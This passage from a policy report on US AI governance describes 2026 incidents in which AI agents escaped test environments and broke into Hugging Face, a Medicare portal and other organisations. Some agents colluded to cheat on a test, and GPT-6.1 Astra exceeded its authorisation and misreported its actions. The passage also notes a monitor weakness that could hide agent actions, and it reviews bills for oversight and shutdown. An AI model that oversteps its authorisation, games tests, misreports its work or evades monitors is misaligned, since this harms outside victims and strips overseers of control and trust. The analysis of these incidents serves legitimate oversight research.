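These shares could be too high or too low, partly because revenue figures for private companies are often projections from a few recent months. A ceiling is the most the government may spend, and spreading the money over several years would reduce the annual share. But the ceilings leave out later agreements, secret contracts, and models that agencies buy through cloud providers or other contractors. Even if this omitted spending increased the total fivefold, the Pentagon would provide less than 2% of a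 company's $60 billion revenue.

Anthropic's behaviour fits this estimate, since the company gave up the contract to keep its two limits. Harris and Cho describe a surge in public use of Claude after the dispute, so Anthropic may even have gained customers, though they also describe greater caution among government contractors. A smaller company would be in a weaker position, because the same contract could be worth 40% of a year's revenue to a company that earns $500 million a year.

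The Pentagon could gain more leverage by spending more. The two defence bills for fiscal 2027 would each authorise about $1.14 trillion. The $800 million is 0.07% of that, whereas 1% would be $11.4 billion, nearly a fifth of revenue for a company with $60 billion in sales. Larger purchases would also make the military more dependent on its suppliers. NSPM-11 tries to avoid this by telling agencies to buy from several companies, which makes it easier to drop a company that either refuses a safety clause or insists on adding its own.

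### What Congress has added

The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, which President Trump signed in December 2025, gives some of these ideas a firmer legal basis. Section 1533 requires the defence department to set up a team to develop a standard way of assessing the AI models it uses. Section 1513 requires a security framework for the AI the department buys, including highly capable models, and provides for writing that framework into contracts. Section 1535 creates a committee to study more advanced systems, including artificial general intelligence, and how the department should govern them. Because these requirements are in statute, a president cannot cancel them by issuing a new memorandum.

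The House passed its version of the fiscal 2027 act by 216 votes to 212 in July 2026, but the Senate bill stalled. In early December, negotiators were still working on a compromise, which would expire unless Congress passed it by 3 January 2027, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the Senate bill to keep humans in authority over lethal force, as O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) report in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*. Another Senate provision would create a command for robotic and autonomous systems with authority over its own operational testing. That could bring more expertise to the tests, but it would let the organisation that wants a weapon help decide whether it is ready.

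If the bill fails, Democrats will write the next one, because they won both chambers in November. Adam Smith, who is in line to chair the House Armed Services Committee, has promised more oversight of the department, including its contracts with private companies.

### How far a contract reaches

A defence contract normally governs only the product an agency buys. Suppose a developer trains a model, uses it internally for AI research, sells it to banks and adapts a copy for the Navy. The Navy can test its copy, and if it finds a dangerous tendency that came from the original training, it can reject the copy. But an ordinary purchase contract gives it no power to stop the developer from using the original model internally or selling it to the banks. The Navy would also see the model only after training had finished.

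Agencies could write clauses that follow the model upstream. They could require a supplier to:

- report the results of capability and propensity tests on the original model, as well as on the government's copy;
- report serious unsanctioned actions during the model's internal deployment;
- protect every copy of the weights to the same security standard;
- let independent inspectors examine training records and the company's monitoring of its own agents.

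NSPM-11 neither requires nor forbids such clauses, although its demand for rapid adoption discourages long negotiations. The software instruction of August 2026 makes a flexible agreement called an "other transaction" a default way to buy software, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CIO Issues Accelerated Mission Software Policy*. These agreements are exempt from many ordinary purchasing rules, so officials have considerable freedom to include or omit upstream clauses.

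A supplier that earns less than 1% of its revenue from the Pentagon may reject a clause that opens its whole research operation to inspection. It would be more likely to accept if every national security agency insisted on the same terms and offered something hard to buy, such as the help against spies in section 4(c). Even then, a developer could avoid the clauses by selling nothing to the government, and the companies with the most to hide would have the strongest reason to do so.

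## The 2026 AI agent breaches checked against the four tools

In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside organisations' systems, and OpenAI cancelled the release of a model that did badly in its alignment tests. The four security tools can be checked against these events by asking whether each tool could have prevented them, detected them, or helped people respond to them.

### The breaches and the cancelled release

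In July, OpenAI was measuring the hacking skill of a research model it never intended to release. The model's agents were supposed to stay in a closed test environment, but on 8 July they reached the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to look for answers to their test. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and copied four private code repositories. Agents running on a commercial model, GPT-5.6 Sol, played a smaller part. Greenblatt (2026), one of the outside investigators, counted about 1,200 agents that helped one another cheat on the test, 700 of which joined the attack.

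OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations during hacking exercises. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding with an outside testing partner. Claude Opus 4.7 reached a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data and continued its attack after recognising that the company was real. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 real computers. An unreleased model broke into a third organisation's application but stopped once it concluded that the target was real. Anthropic has since described a fourth incident.

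The Medicare breach happened earlier, on 19 June, but became public later. In an internal test, OpenAI asked an agent to research medical spending. The agent broke into a statistics portal run for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the agent viewed unpublished aggregate statistics and internal file names, but no individual's medical or financial data.

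OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September, after internal tests showed that the model sometimes went beyond what users had authorised and gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. The model did not break into anything. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". OpenAI planned to keep refining the underlying model, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*.

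All these events happened at American companies that could lawfully own the chips they used. Several of the models were unreleased, and the commercial models ran without some of their usual safeguards. No adversary was directing the agents. Fortune (2026) reports that a Hugging Face employee who helped investigate the July attack concluded that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

### What each tool could have done

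Chip controls would not have applied to any of these events, because an American company needs no BIS licence to run its own models on its own chips in the United States. A domestic reporting rule would have helped little. Under the rule BIS proposed in 2024, officials might have learned from a quarterly report that the research model existed, but the break-in at Hugging Face lasted only three days.

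Only the strictest form of model weight protection could have prevented the Hugging Face attack. Complete isolation from outside networks, which RAND reserves for its highest security level, would have kept the agents from reaching Hugging Face if OpenAI had applied it to the test environment. A limit on outbound data that would delay the theft of model weights for weeks would hardly slow an attack, because an attacker's commands may take up only a few kilobytes.

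Isolation would have been less useful in the other two cases. Anthropic ran its exercises on infrastructure with no access to its sensitive internal systems, so a standard written to protect weights might not have covered those exercises. The Medicare agent was supposed to search online, so isolating it would have made its task impossible.

Control over the weights did help OpenAI respond. By 23 July it had stopped the research model's workloads and locked down its weights, which made it harder for anyone inside the company to run the model again.

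Classified testing under the White House order could not have caught the breaches, because officials did not finish the framework until August. Even if a similar framework had existed in July, it would probably have missed the model mainly responsible, since OpenAI had no reason to submit a model it never planned to release. Officials reviewed GPT-5.6 and Claude Mythos 5 that summer, and both were involved in breaches. The results are secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether the reviewers saw any warning signs.

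Testing the finished product can also give a misleadingly good result. After the July attack, OpenAI measured how often a model compromised infrastructure during the same kind of test. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the software and instructions used in ChatGPT. If a model did this in 10% of laboratory runs but 0.1% of runs as a product, a government tester who ran the product 100 times would have less than a 10% chance of seeing the behaviour even once.

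GPT-6.1 Astra is the case best suited to testing before release, because OpenAI intended to sell it. A government propensity test could have found the same faults. But the NSA's benchmark measures hacking ability, not whether a model reports its actions honestly.

Defence procurement rules would not have applied to the breaches, because none of the agents was working for a US agency. The Pentagon had also excluded Anthropic's products in March, a month before the company's first incident, so it had no new contract in which to demand better behaviour. If a contract had required the supplier to report unsanctioned actions by its internal agents, officials could have learned of the Medicare breach in August instead of September. An agency could have refused to buy GPT-6.1 Astra, citing NSPM-11's requirement that systems be steerable and controllable.

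Each entry in the table lists the stages at which a tool could have helped. "None" means it would not have helped at any stage.

| Event | Chip export controls | Protection of weights | Classified testing | Defence procurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | None | Prevention, with complete isolation; response, by locking down the weights | None for the research model; possible detection for GPT-5.6 Sol | Detection, if a contract required incident reports |
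| Anthropic's three incidents | None | Prevention, if the rules covered the partner's test environment | Possible detection, with propensity tests | None, because the Pentagon had excluded the company |
| Medicare portal | None | None, because the agent needed the internet | None, unless testers also examined internal agents | Detection, if a contract required incident reports |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | None | None | Detection, with propensity tests | Response, by refusing to buy |

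Most of the useful entries are conditional and describe stricter versions of the tools than those in force in 2026.

### Who noticed, and how long it took

Hugging Face discovered the July attack itself and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity in its systems three days later. On 20 July its responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after its own investigation. The two companies realized from this match that they were probably investigating the same attack.

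Neither of the two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had noticed the intrusion. The Australian government had not detected its breach either, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said investigators would examine why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

| Breach | Who found it first | Days until the developer knew | Days until it told the victim | Days until the public learned who was responsible |
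|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, from 11 July | Hugging Face | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| Anthropic's earliest incident, in April | Anthropic | 85–114 | 88–117 | 91–120 |
| Medicare portal, 19 June | OpenAI | Up to 54 | 83 | 97 |

Once Anthropic knew, it told its partner and began contacting the victims within three days. OpenAI took about four weeks to report the Medicare breach, and said it had spent the time "validating and investigating the facts". It then emailed an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, uses for security tips from the public. Staff first saw the email almost 36 hours later, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in parliament. The news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute. OpenAI was responsible for most of the delay, but the government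 had no quick way to pass on a warning about an AI agent.

Ordinary security work limited the damage in several places. Mythos 5 published malicious software on a public registry, which automatically removed it after about an hour. OpenAI deleted 22 administrator accounts that its agents had created, cut the test environment's connections to the internet, and hired the security company CrowdStrike to check its findings. These measures work whether the intruder is a person or an AI system, so governments have good reason to keep security agencies involved.

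Security staff were less good at recognising misalignment. An OpenAI team had seen agents communicating without permission and reaching the internet in late May. On 27 June a security alert led responders to the hacking test, but the staff on call advised that it did not need to stop. OpenAI later acknowledged that the leaders handling a further incident in early July had not understood why the agents' communication mattered. The company already had monitors that read models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it was not running them on these tests. It calculated afterwards that the current version of the monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

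### Who decided on the pauses

The companies' published accounts describe the pauses that followed as their own decisions. Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on 23 July, the day it found the first suspicious transcripts. It also paused some training, according to an AI-generated database entry, the OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026).

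OpenAI stopped training and running the research model on 25 July. In August it announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for its latest models intended for release. It said it wanted time to strengthen its test environments and extend its monitoring (Constellation Research, *OpenAI*). Its largest planned training run was still on hold on 26 August.

A second pause followed on 20 September, after a different research model got online during training. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, but staff did not stop the run until about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. The alert still came much sooner than the response in July, when the agents had been online for 11 days before the company began to contain them. In August OpenAI had told its responders to pause activity behind the most severe alerts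 if they could not rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes. It is not publicly known whether this alert counted as one of the most severe.

OpenAI then suspended training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. It restarted 11 days later, on 1 October, and did not need any outside body's approval. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, the two organisations whose staff had investigated the July attack, reported several weaknesses from an earlier pilot review. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this.

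The US government had shown in June, with its 90-minute directive to Anthropic, that it could act much faster. But that directive concerned models Anthropic was already offering to customers. BIS would have found it harder to apply its export-control authority to a research model that only a few OpenAI employees could use. The Australian government set up a taskforce, began considering whether anyone had committed a crime, and plans AI safety legislation for 2027. However, it could not inspect or stop a model in an American data centre.

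The voluntary pauses count in the companies' favour. OpenAI says its new security requirements caused great cost and delay, and it gave up a product launch over GPT-6.1 Astra's behaviour. But a company that chooses to pause also chooses which work stops and when it resumes, and a competitor close behind gives it a reason to resume early.

### How much do accidents in testing say about catastrophe?

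Sceptics can fairly call these events testing accidents with limited damage. The intruders took no patient records in Australia and, in the worst of Anthropic's incidents, reached several hundred rows of data. Anthropic considers its cases "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", because it had given its models false information about their surroundings and told them to attack something. It found no sign that any model was pursuing a goal of its own. The developers had also switched off safeguards that they say would have blocked or flagged much of the behaviour. Anthropic found only six affected runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500.

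This is a good argument against treating the breaches as near-catastrophes, but it has weaknesses. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did not have the excuse of mistakenly believing they were in a simulation, and they sometimes acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was probably unauthorised. A low rate per run can also still mean many intrusions at the scale on which these companies work. OpenAI found the Medicare breach in a review that covered billions of runs. Even at a thousandth of Anthropic's rate, or one intrusion in 23.5 million runs, a billion runs would produce more than 40 intrusions.

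The number of known cases has also grown. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler reasonably concluded in *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents* that the first two disclosures did not establish an industry pattern. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers defied users' intentions, escaped tests or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. These counts partly reflect more thorough searching, so they do not prove that agents' behaviour is getting worse.

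The first to act in these breaches were a victim's security team, the developers' own staff and a software registry, and similar groups would probably act first in a worse case. In the companies' accounts, no US security agency was the first to detect or contain any of the breaches. A more destructive attack might well lead the government to use emergency powers, as it did with Anthropic's models in June, but officials would first have to learn that an internal model was responsible. In the April and June breaches, people outside the company did not learn this for months.

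Outside investigators depended on the developer too. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe six days of work on OpenAI's premises and say that, apart from the redactions they point out, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI requested the investigation and limited it to the events of 7 to 13 July. That excluded the first warning signs in May and the further intrusions into OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. METR wants independent experts to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with access to the models and their training data, but for now a developer can refuse.

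## What can compel a domestic developer

A developer can refuse an independent investigation because no federal law requires it to accept one. A law could make a developer disclose what it knows, fix a fault, delay a release, or stop work on a model. The American laws now in force mostly require disclosure. Three bills in Congress would go further, but they differ widely in which systems and dangers they cover.

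### State laws

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, and its heavier duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish and follow their security policies and a framework for managing catastrophic risk. They must also send the state regular summaries of catastrophic risks from using their models internally, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

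California's SB 53 defines catastrophic risk to include a model evading the control of its developer or user, if the incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. But developers must report a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. They may also have to report a model that deceives them to get around controls, unless this happens during a test designed to provoke deception. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so California law probably did not require OpenAI to report it.

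New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois's SB 315 adds outside audits. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes the transparency provisions of all three states' laws as substantially identical, so New York and Illinois presumably treat loss of control much as California does.

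A company can comply with these laws without revealing much. Bullock notes that xAI meets California's requirements with a framework that describes its safety practices only in general terms. He also expects the Illinois audits to weaken over time, because developers choose and pay their own auditors and the law gives no agency explicit power to set detailed standards. None of the three laws lets a state official delay a release or halt a training run. New York's legislature first passed a version that banned the release of models posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final law omits the ban.

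### The EU AI Act and the White House Accord

The EU AI Act applies to American companies that offer their models in Europe. Developers of models with systemic risk must test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and provide adequate cybersecurity. The accompanying code of practice lists loss of control as one of four risks that companies must always assess. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $60 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be $1.8 billion, compared with $1 million for one violation in California.

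The Commission can also require a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict or withdraw a model in Europe, but it has no power to stop a training run in the United States. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The research model that attacked Hugging Face was never meant for release, so the Act probably would not have covered it.

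Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. The Associated Press reported that they promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and sets no penalty for breaking it. The Federal Trade Commission could in principle treat a broken public promise as a deceptive business practice, but it would be punishing the company for misleading people, so a company that had promised little would face little risk of enforcement.

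### Three federal bills

All three bills were still before House committees in the autumn of 2026.

| | American AI Security Act | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts | NSA, under Commerce Department rules | Department of Homeland Security | Commerce Department |
| When the government can intervene | Before a covered model's release | After an incident outside structured testing | When a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk |
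| Loss of control | Not among the listed hazards | Named | Named |
| Models kept inside the company | No review unless it plans to release them | Probably covered if it also sells advanced models | Covered |
| Strongest power | Delay release for up to 60 days and recommend changes | Order a shutdown | Suspend development, release or internal use |

Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November. MeriTalk reports that the bill would require developers to give the NSA access to a covered model and information about its training, safety tests and planned release. The NSA would have 30 days to examine whether the model could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons, and could take another 30 if necessary. The developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before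 releasing the model. This would reverse the policy in section 3(c) of the White House order, which rules out mandatory licensing.

The bill is strongest on misuse. Its list of hazards does not include a model's tendency to exceed its instructions or misreport its actions, the faults that led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. The review would also come too late to prevent harm during internal deployment, and a model that was never released would not need one. If the government missed the review deadline, the developer could release its model. That protects companies from indefinite delay, but if the NSA lacked staff, the review would do little more than delay release.

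### Would the Kill Switch Act have covered Hugging Face?

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points to two limits that could have put that attack outside the bill's scope. The bill excludes incidents during structured testing, and it covers only systems offered to third parties.

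The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) confirms the first limit, because it counts an incident only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". A lawyer could argue that the test ended once the agents reached the internet, since the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment. But an internal hacking evaluation easily fits "other structured testing", which the bill does not define. Fox News' *AI kill switch bill could shut down rogue models* also concludes that the attack would probably not have triggered the bill's powers.

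The second limit is less clear than the press account suggests. A company is covered only if it offers a system to third parties and earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous year. The technology itself only has to have been developed with computing power that would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. OpenAI sells advanced models, so it would probably be a covered company, and the rules could then apply to its unreleased models too. A company that kept all its models for its own use would not be covered.

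Under the testing exclusion, Homeland Security might have been able to act on the incident of 20 September but not on the July attack, which did far more harm. In the September incident, an OpenAI research model got online during training, which is not obviously a form of testing. The department could not easily correct this disparity, because the bill requires it to update the definitions of a covered company and covered technology every year but gives it no power to update the definition of an incident. Congress should remove the exclusion for any test in which a system affects people or computers outside the test.

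The bill's definition of an incident is broad in other ways. It includes interference with a lawful shutdown order, a system hiding its actions from a monitor, and loss of control, even if none of these causes injury or financial loss. It also includes unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage.

After an incident, the department could order the company to stop running the system, cut off users or shut it down. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but would have to obey in the meantime. Defying an order could cost $20 million a day. The department could not use this emergency power before an incident, even if a test had shown that one was likely. Its listed powers also concern systems that are already running. The list is not exhaustive, but a developer could argue in court that an order to halt training went beyond it.

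### What the FRONTIER Act would require

U.S. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in July. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations and places heavier duties on bigger companies.

- Every frontier developer would publish a report when it released a model, and tell the Commerce Department about critical safety incidents within 72 hours.
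- A large developer would also publish and follow a safety framework, hire an independent auditor every year, and report regularly on the risks from its internal use of models. This tier covers companies with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years.
- A very large developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending over the same period, would also hire a government-licensed verifier to judge whether its safety measures were adequate.

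A loss of control would be reportable even if it harmed nobody, and the bill has no general exclusion for testing. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an online commentary, says this covers any model that breaks out of its test environment. That reading is plausible, although the bill does not define loss of control. Under it, OpenAI would have had to report in late May, when a team saw agents reaching the internet, about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. The report would have gone confidentially to the Commerce Department, and the incident provisions do not require a developer to warn the victim.

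The verifier could recommend corrections, and the developer would have to answer in writing within 14 days. The bill largely leaves it to later regulations to set when a developer must make the corrections. The standard is also questionable because a model's safety measures are acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A model expected to bring $100 billion in benefits could pass despite a 1% chance of causing $5 trillion in damage, because the expected loss would be $50 billion.

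The bill's most important power is the emergency order, which would let the commerce secretary suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk, without waiting for an incident. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days, renewable on a new finding. Violations could cost $10 million a day, and wilful violations would be crimes. Of the three bills, this one comes closest to letting the government stop a domestic developer. But the secretary would have to find a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The Hugging Face attack would have been much easier to report under the bill than to use as grounds for suspending the model.

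The bill has other gaps. It would let officials raise the 10^26 threshold but not lower it as algorithms improve. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government, so it would do little about officials who misuse AI without breaking the law. It also would not require developers to contain their systems in any particular way. In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam sought to add containment language, as Kelley (2026) reports in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*.

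### The dispute over state law

As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new transparency, audit or incident-reporting obligations on developers where these concern catastrophic risk. According to Trahan's summary, the clause targets laws such as those in California, New York and Illinois. An earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, would have blocked for three years all state laws "specifically regulating" the development of AI models. The House Democratic Commission on AI declined to support that draft, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026).

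Supporters want one national standard so that developers do not face different rules in different states. Bullock thinks it would be very reasonable to replace state catastrophic-risk laws with robust federal ones covering the same matters, but he opposed the broader ban in the draft. Such a replacement would improve the reporting of misalignment, because the federal definition of an incident does not require an injury. But it would also stop states from acting if Congress later failed to update the law.

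On 19 November, Trahan proposed a federal minimum that would leave stricter state laws in place. Lieu also wants a minimum and is drafting his own bill on testing, audits and disclosure. Lau and colleagues report that Obernolte had not agreed to Trahan's changes by 1 December and that she might go ahead without him.

Losing Republican support would hurt the bills' chances even after the Democrats' election victory. Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate, so they would need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster, and 11 Republican senators and about 30 Republican representatives to override a presidential veto. The present bills expire on 3 January 2027 if Congress hasn't passed them, and sponsors would then have to reintroduce them.

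The new Congress will also have more ambitious proposals to consider. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would pause advanced AI development until the government set up an agency to protect the public. Senator Maria Cantwell, who may chair the Commerce Committee, has released a framework that names loss of control and escape from test environments, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). Her staff have not yet decided how the government would enforce it.

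### Could the president use emergency powers?

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the president, after declaring a national emergency, block transactions and property in which foreigners have an interest, but only if the threat comes wholly or substantially from outside the United States. The law could cover a foreign state's plot to steal a model, but it would be a poor fit for a misaligned model that an American company was training in Texas, even if the company had foreign investors.

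The Defense Production Act does apply to domestic companies. It lets the president demand information, give defence orders priority over other work, and allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence. If the government ordered a data centre to use its chips for an urgent military project, a developer training a model there might have to pause, but only as a side effect. If the president gave the order mainly to stop the training, the developer would have a strong case in court, because the Act is designed to support production rather than prevent it.

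Section 706 of the Communications Act lets the president close wire communication facilities during a war or a threat of war. At most, this might allow the president to order a data centre disconnected from the internet. That could help contain a model, but training can continue without an outside connection.

Without a suitable statute, the president would have to rely on constitutional powers. In 1952 President Truman ordered the seizure of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* that he had no authority to do so. Several justices gave weight to Congress's earlier decision to reject such a power. If Congress debated an emergency power over AI training and voted it down, a president who later claimed it would be in a weaker position.

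No existing emergency power clearly lets the government stop a domestic training run for safety reasons. An order might still work for a while, because a company could obey first and sue later. Anthropic obeyed the export-control directive in June, although Bullock calls the directive's legal basis potentially questionable and objects that the company received no due process. Relying on improvised orders would be risky in an emergency, because a company that thought an order was unlawful might refuse to obey until a judge ruled.

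### The case against compulsion

Opponents argue that regulation would slow American developers and help China. Representative Erin Houchin makes a similar argument about conflicting state laws in FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. Gottheimer replies that the aim is to "win the race the right way", according to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*.

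How far a delay sets a company back depends on what the government delays. If the NSA took 30 days to review each of a company's four yearly releases, each model would come out a month late, but the delays would not add up over the year, because the company could train the next model during each review. UK AISI found that closed models led open ones at hacking by four to seven months. A one-month delay would use up between a seventh and a quarter of that lead in released products, but none of the lead inside the company. Suspending development for 90 days would set the company back much more, so it makes sense to reserve that power for emergencies.

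Another objection is that the science is too weak to support binding rules. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which comments on a proposed federal framework, notes that the methods and metrics needed to evaluate loss of control do not yet exist. This is a serious problem for any rule that requires a model to pass a propensity test, but less of a problem for incident reporting, since a company does not need a mature metric to report that its agents have broken into someone's servers.

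Bullock argues that the government should start now because it cannot build expertise in days or even months. The FRONTIER Act's timetable supports his argument. If the bill became law on 1 March 2027, the rules for licensing verifiers would be due by 28 August. If the department licensed the first suitable verifier three months later, the largest developers would have until late November 2028 to hire one. That deadline is well over a year after the earliest date that Anthropic considers plausible for fully automated AI research.

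Industry could also capture the verifiers who are supposed to check it. Under the FRONTIER Act, verifiers would depend on fees from developers and be immune from almost all lawsuits over catastrophes caused by models they assessed. Bullock had expected the threat of lawsuits to be the main deterrent to lax auditing in Illinois. The FRONTIER Act instead relies on conflict-of-interest rules, the threat of losing a licence, and annual reviews of verifiers' independence by the Government Accountability Office. Competent officials would have to enforce these safeguards. J.B. Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen said of the earlier draft that without federal workers to pursue violations, "it's just words on paper", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

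Capture could also happen inside the government. The FRONTIER Act gives the final decision on emergency orders to the commerce secretary, who also appoints the official responsible for AI security. House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia holdings linked to the current secretary's family influenced his decisions on chips. They have not established that the holdings did, but a secretary with such a conflict of interest could spare a favoured developer from an order or suspend its rival.

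The government has already shown it will act against a developer without a law designed for the purpose. The FRONTIER Act would require the secretary to state the basis for an order and the conditions for lifting it, send the order to Congress and justify it at a hearing if the developer asked for one. The Act would also be the only authority any federal official could use to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Because of these limits, a developer worried about political favouritism would be better protected under the Act than if it faced another 90-minute directive.

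## Effects on international coordination

Neither the United States nor China can use its own laws to stop a training run in the other country. If both governments wanted to hold back dangerous systems, each would need confidence that the other was doing so too. The four security tools affect that confidence, although nobody designed them to.

### What an agreement would need

Suppose the United States and China agreed that neither would train a model with more than 10^26 operations until its developer had passed certain safety checks. They would need shared definitions, such as what counts as one training run, and evidence that the other side was complying. About 32,500 H100s could finish a run of that size in 90 days, so inspectors who came every 90 days on known dates could miss a whole run. If inspectors instead had a 50% chance each month of finding a secret cluster, they would have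 an 87.5% chance of finding it before the run ended.

Accidents could destroy an agreement as easily as cheating could. If an American company's agents began attacking Chinese hospitals on their own initiative, officials in Beijing might reasonably suspect the Pentagon. An incident channel would let American officials explain what had happened before China retaliated.

Each government would also need a reason to stay in the agreement. Suppose a secret project needed a year to produce a decisive advantage, and the other side would notice after three months and need another three to restart its own work. The government that cheated would gain a six-month head start, which is not enough to win, and would lose the agreement.

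A government's reason to stay in an agreement also depends on what its leaders believe. A government that thinks a runaway system would harm everyone will see cheating as a danger to itself, while one that thinks the winner takes everything has a strong motive to cheat. President Trump expressed both views at a press conference on 20 November 2026. "Whoever wins SI wins," he said of super intelligence, his preferred term for AI, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). He also said the technology "may be too super", as KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports.

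### Chip controls as something to trade

Supporters of chip controls can argue that the controls make an agreement easier in two ways. First, they keep the number of necessary parties small, because a state without enough chips cannot train a frontier model, so it does not have to sign. This makes monitoring simpler, since the number of relationships to monitor rises from one with two parties to 45 with ten. Second, the controls give the United States something to offer, such as better chips in return for inspections.

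The first argument fits the current controls poorly, because they mainly restrict customers from China and other countries under arms embargoes. A rich country that is friendly to Washington can usually buy what it needs. The second argument is stronger, because China and the United States already relax export controls to keep talks going. China has suspended its restrictions on selling gallium, germanium and other strategic materials to the United States until 27 January 2027. A Chinese trade researcher described this as "continued goodwill and flexibility" in Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026).

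How much China would concede in exchange for looser American controls depends on how badly it wants the chips. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that there was a "paucity of orders" for the H200, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He attributed this to China's efforts to build its own chips. But two Chinese ministries objected to the November rule on remote access, which suggests that China still values the more advanced chips its companies can rent abroad.

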